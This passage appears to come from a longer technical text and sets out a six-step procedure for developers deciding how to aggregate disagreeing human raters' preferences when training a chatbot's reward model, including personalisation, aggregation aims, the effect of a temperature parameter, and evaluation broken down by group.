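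### A decision procedure

The choice can differ between kinds of prompt, such as factual questions, writing style and contested moral issues, so a developer should go through these steps separately for each kind.

1. Decide whether the raters' preferences should settle the matter at all. For questions of fact, check the answer against evidence. For requests that could harm other people, set a limit that user preferences can't override.
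2. Ask some raters the same question twice, with a "no preference" option, and compare the fitted model's predictions with the actual choice shares on sets of at least three responses. If the disagreement looks like error and the model fits, use one score.
3. If the disagreement persists, find out whether users can get different answers. Start with the simplest methods: a setting, a clarifying question, or two versions in one response. Use group or personal reward models only if they predict choices by new people clearly better than one score does, and if users accept the use of their data.
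4. If everyone must get the same answer, choose the aim before looking at which response wins. Use average win rates for broad acceptability and direct majority votes for majority rule. For mean utility or the protection of minorities, collect evidence of how strongly people feel, and state how the analysis compares one person's utility with another's.
5. Calculate what the chosen τ does to typical splits. If a 60–40 disagreement becomes 98–2, decide whether that is acceptable for this kind of prompt. If not, increase τ or use a method that controls variety separately.
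6. Test the finished chatbot on people who didn't supply the training data, and report the results for each group as well as the average. Include the starting model and a random choice among reasonable responses as baselines, since the coffee study found that training for the average can leave some groups worse off than chance.
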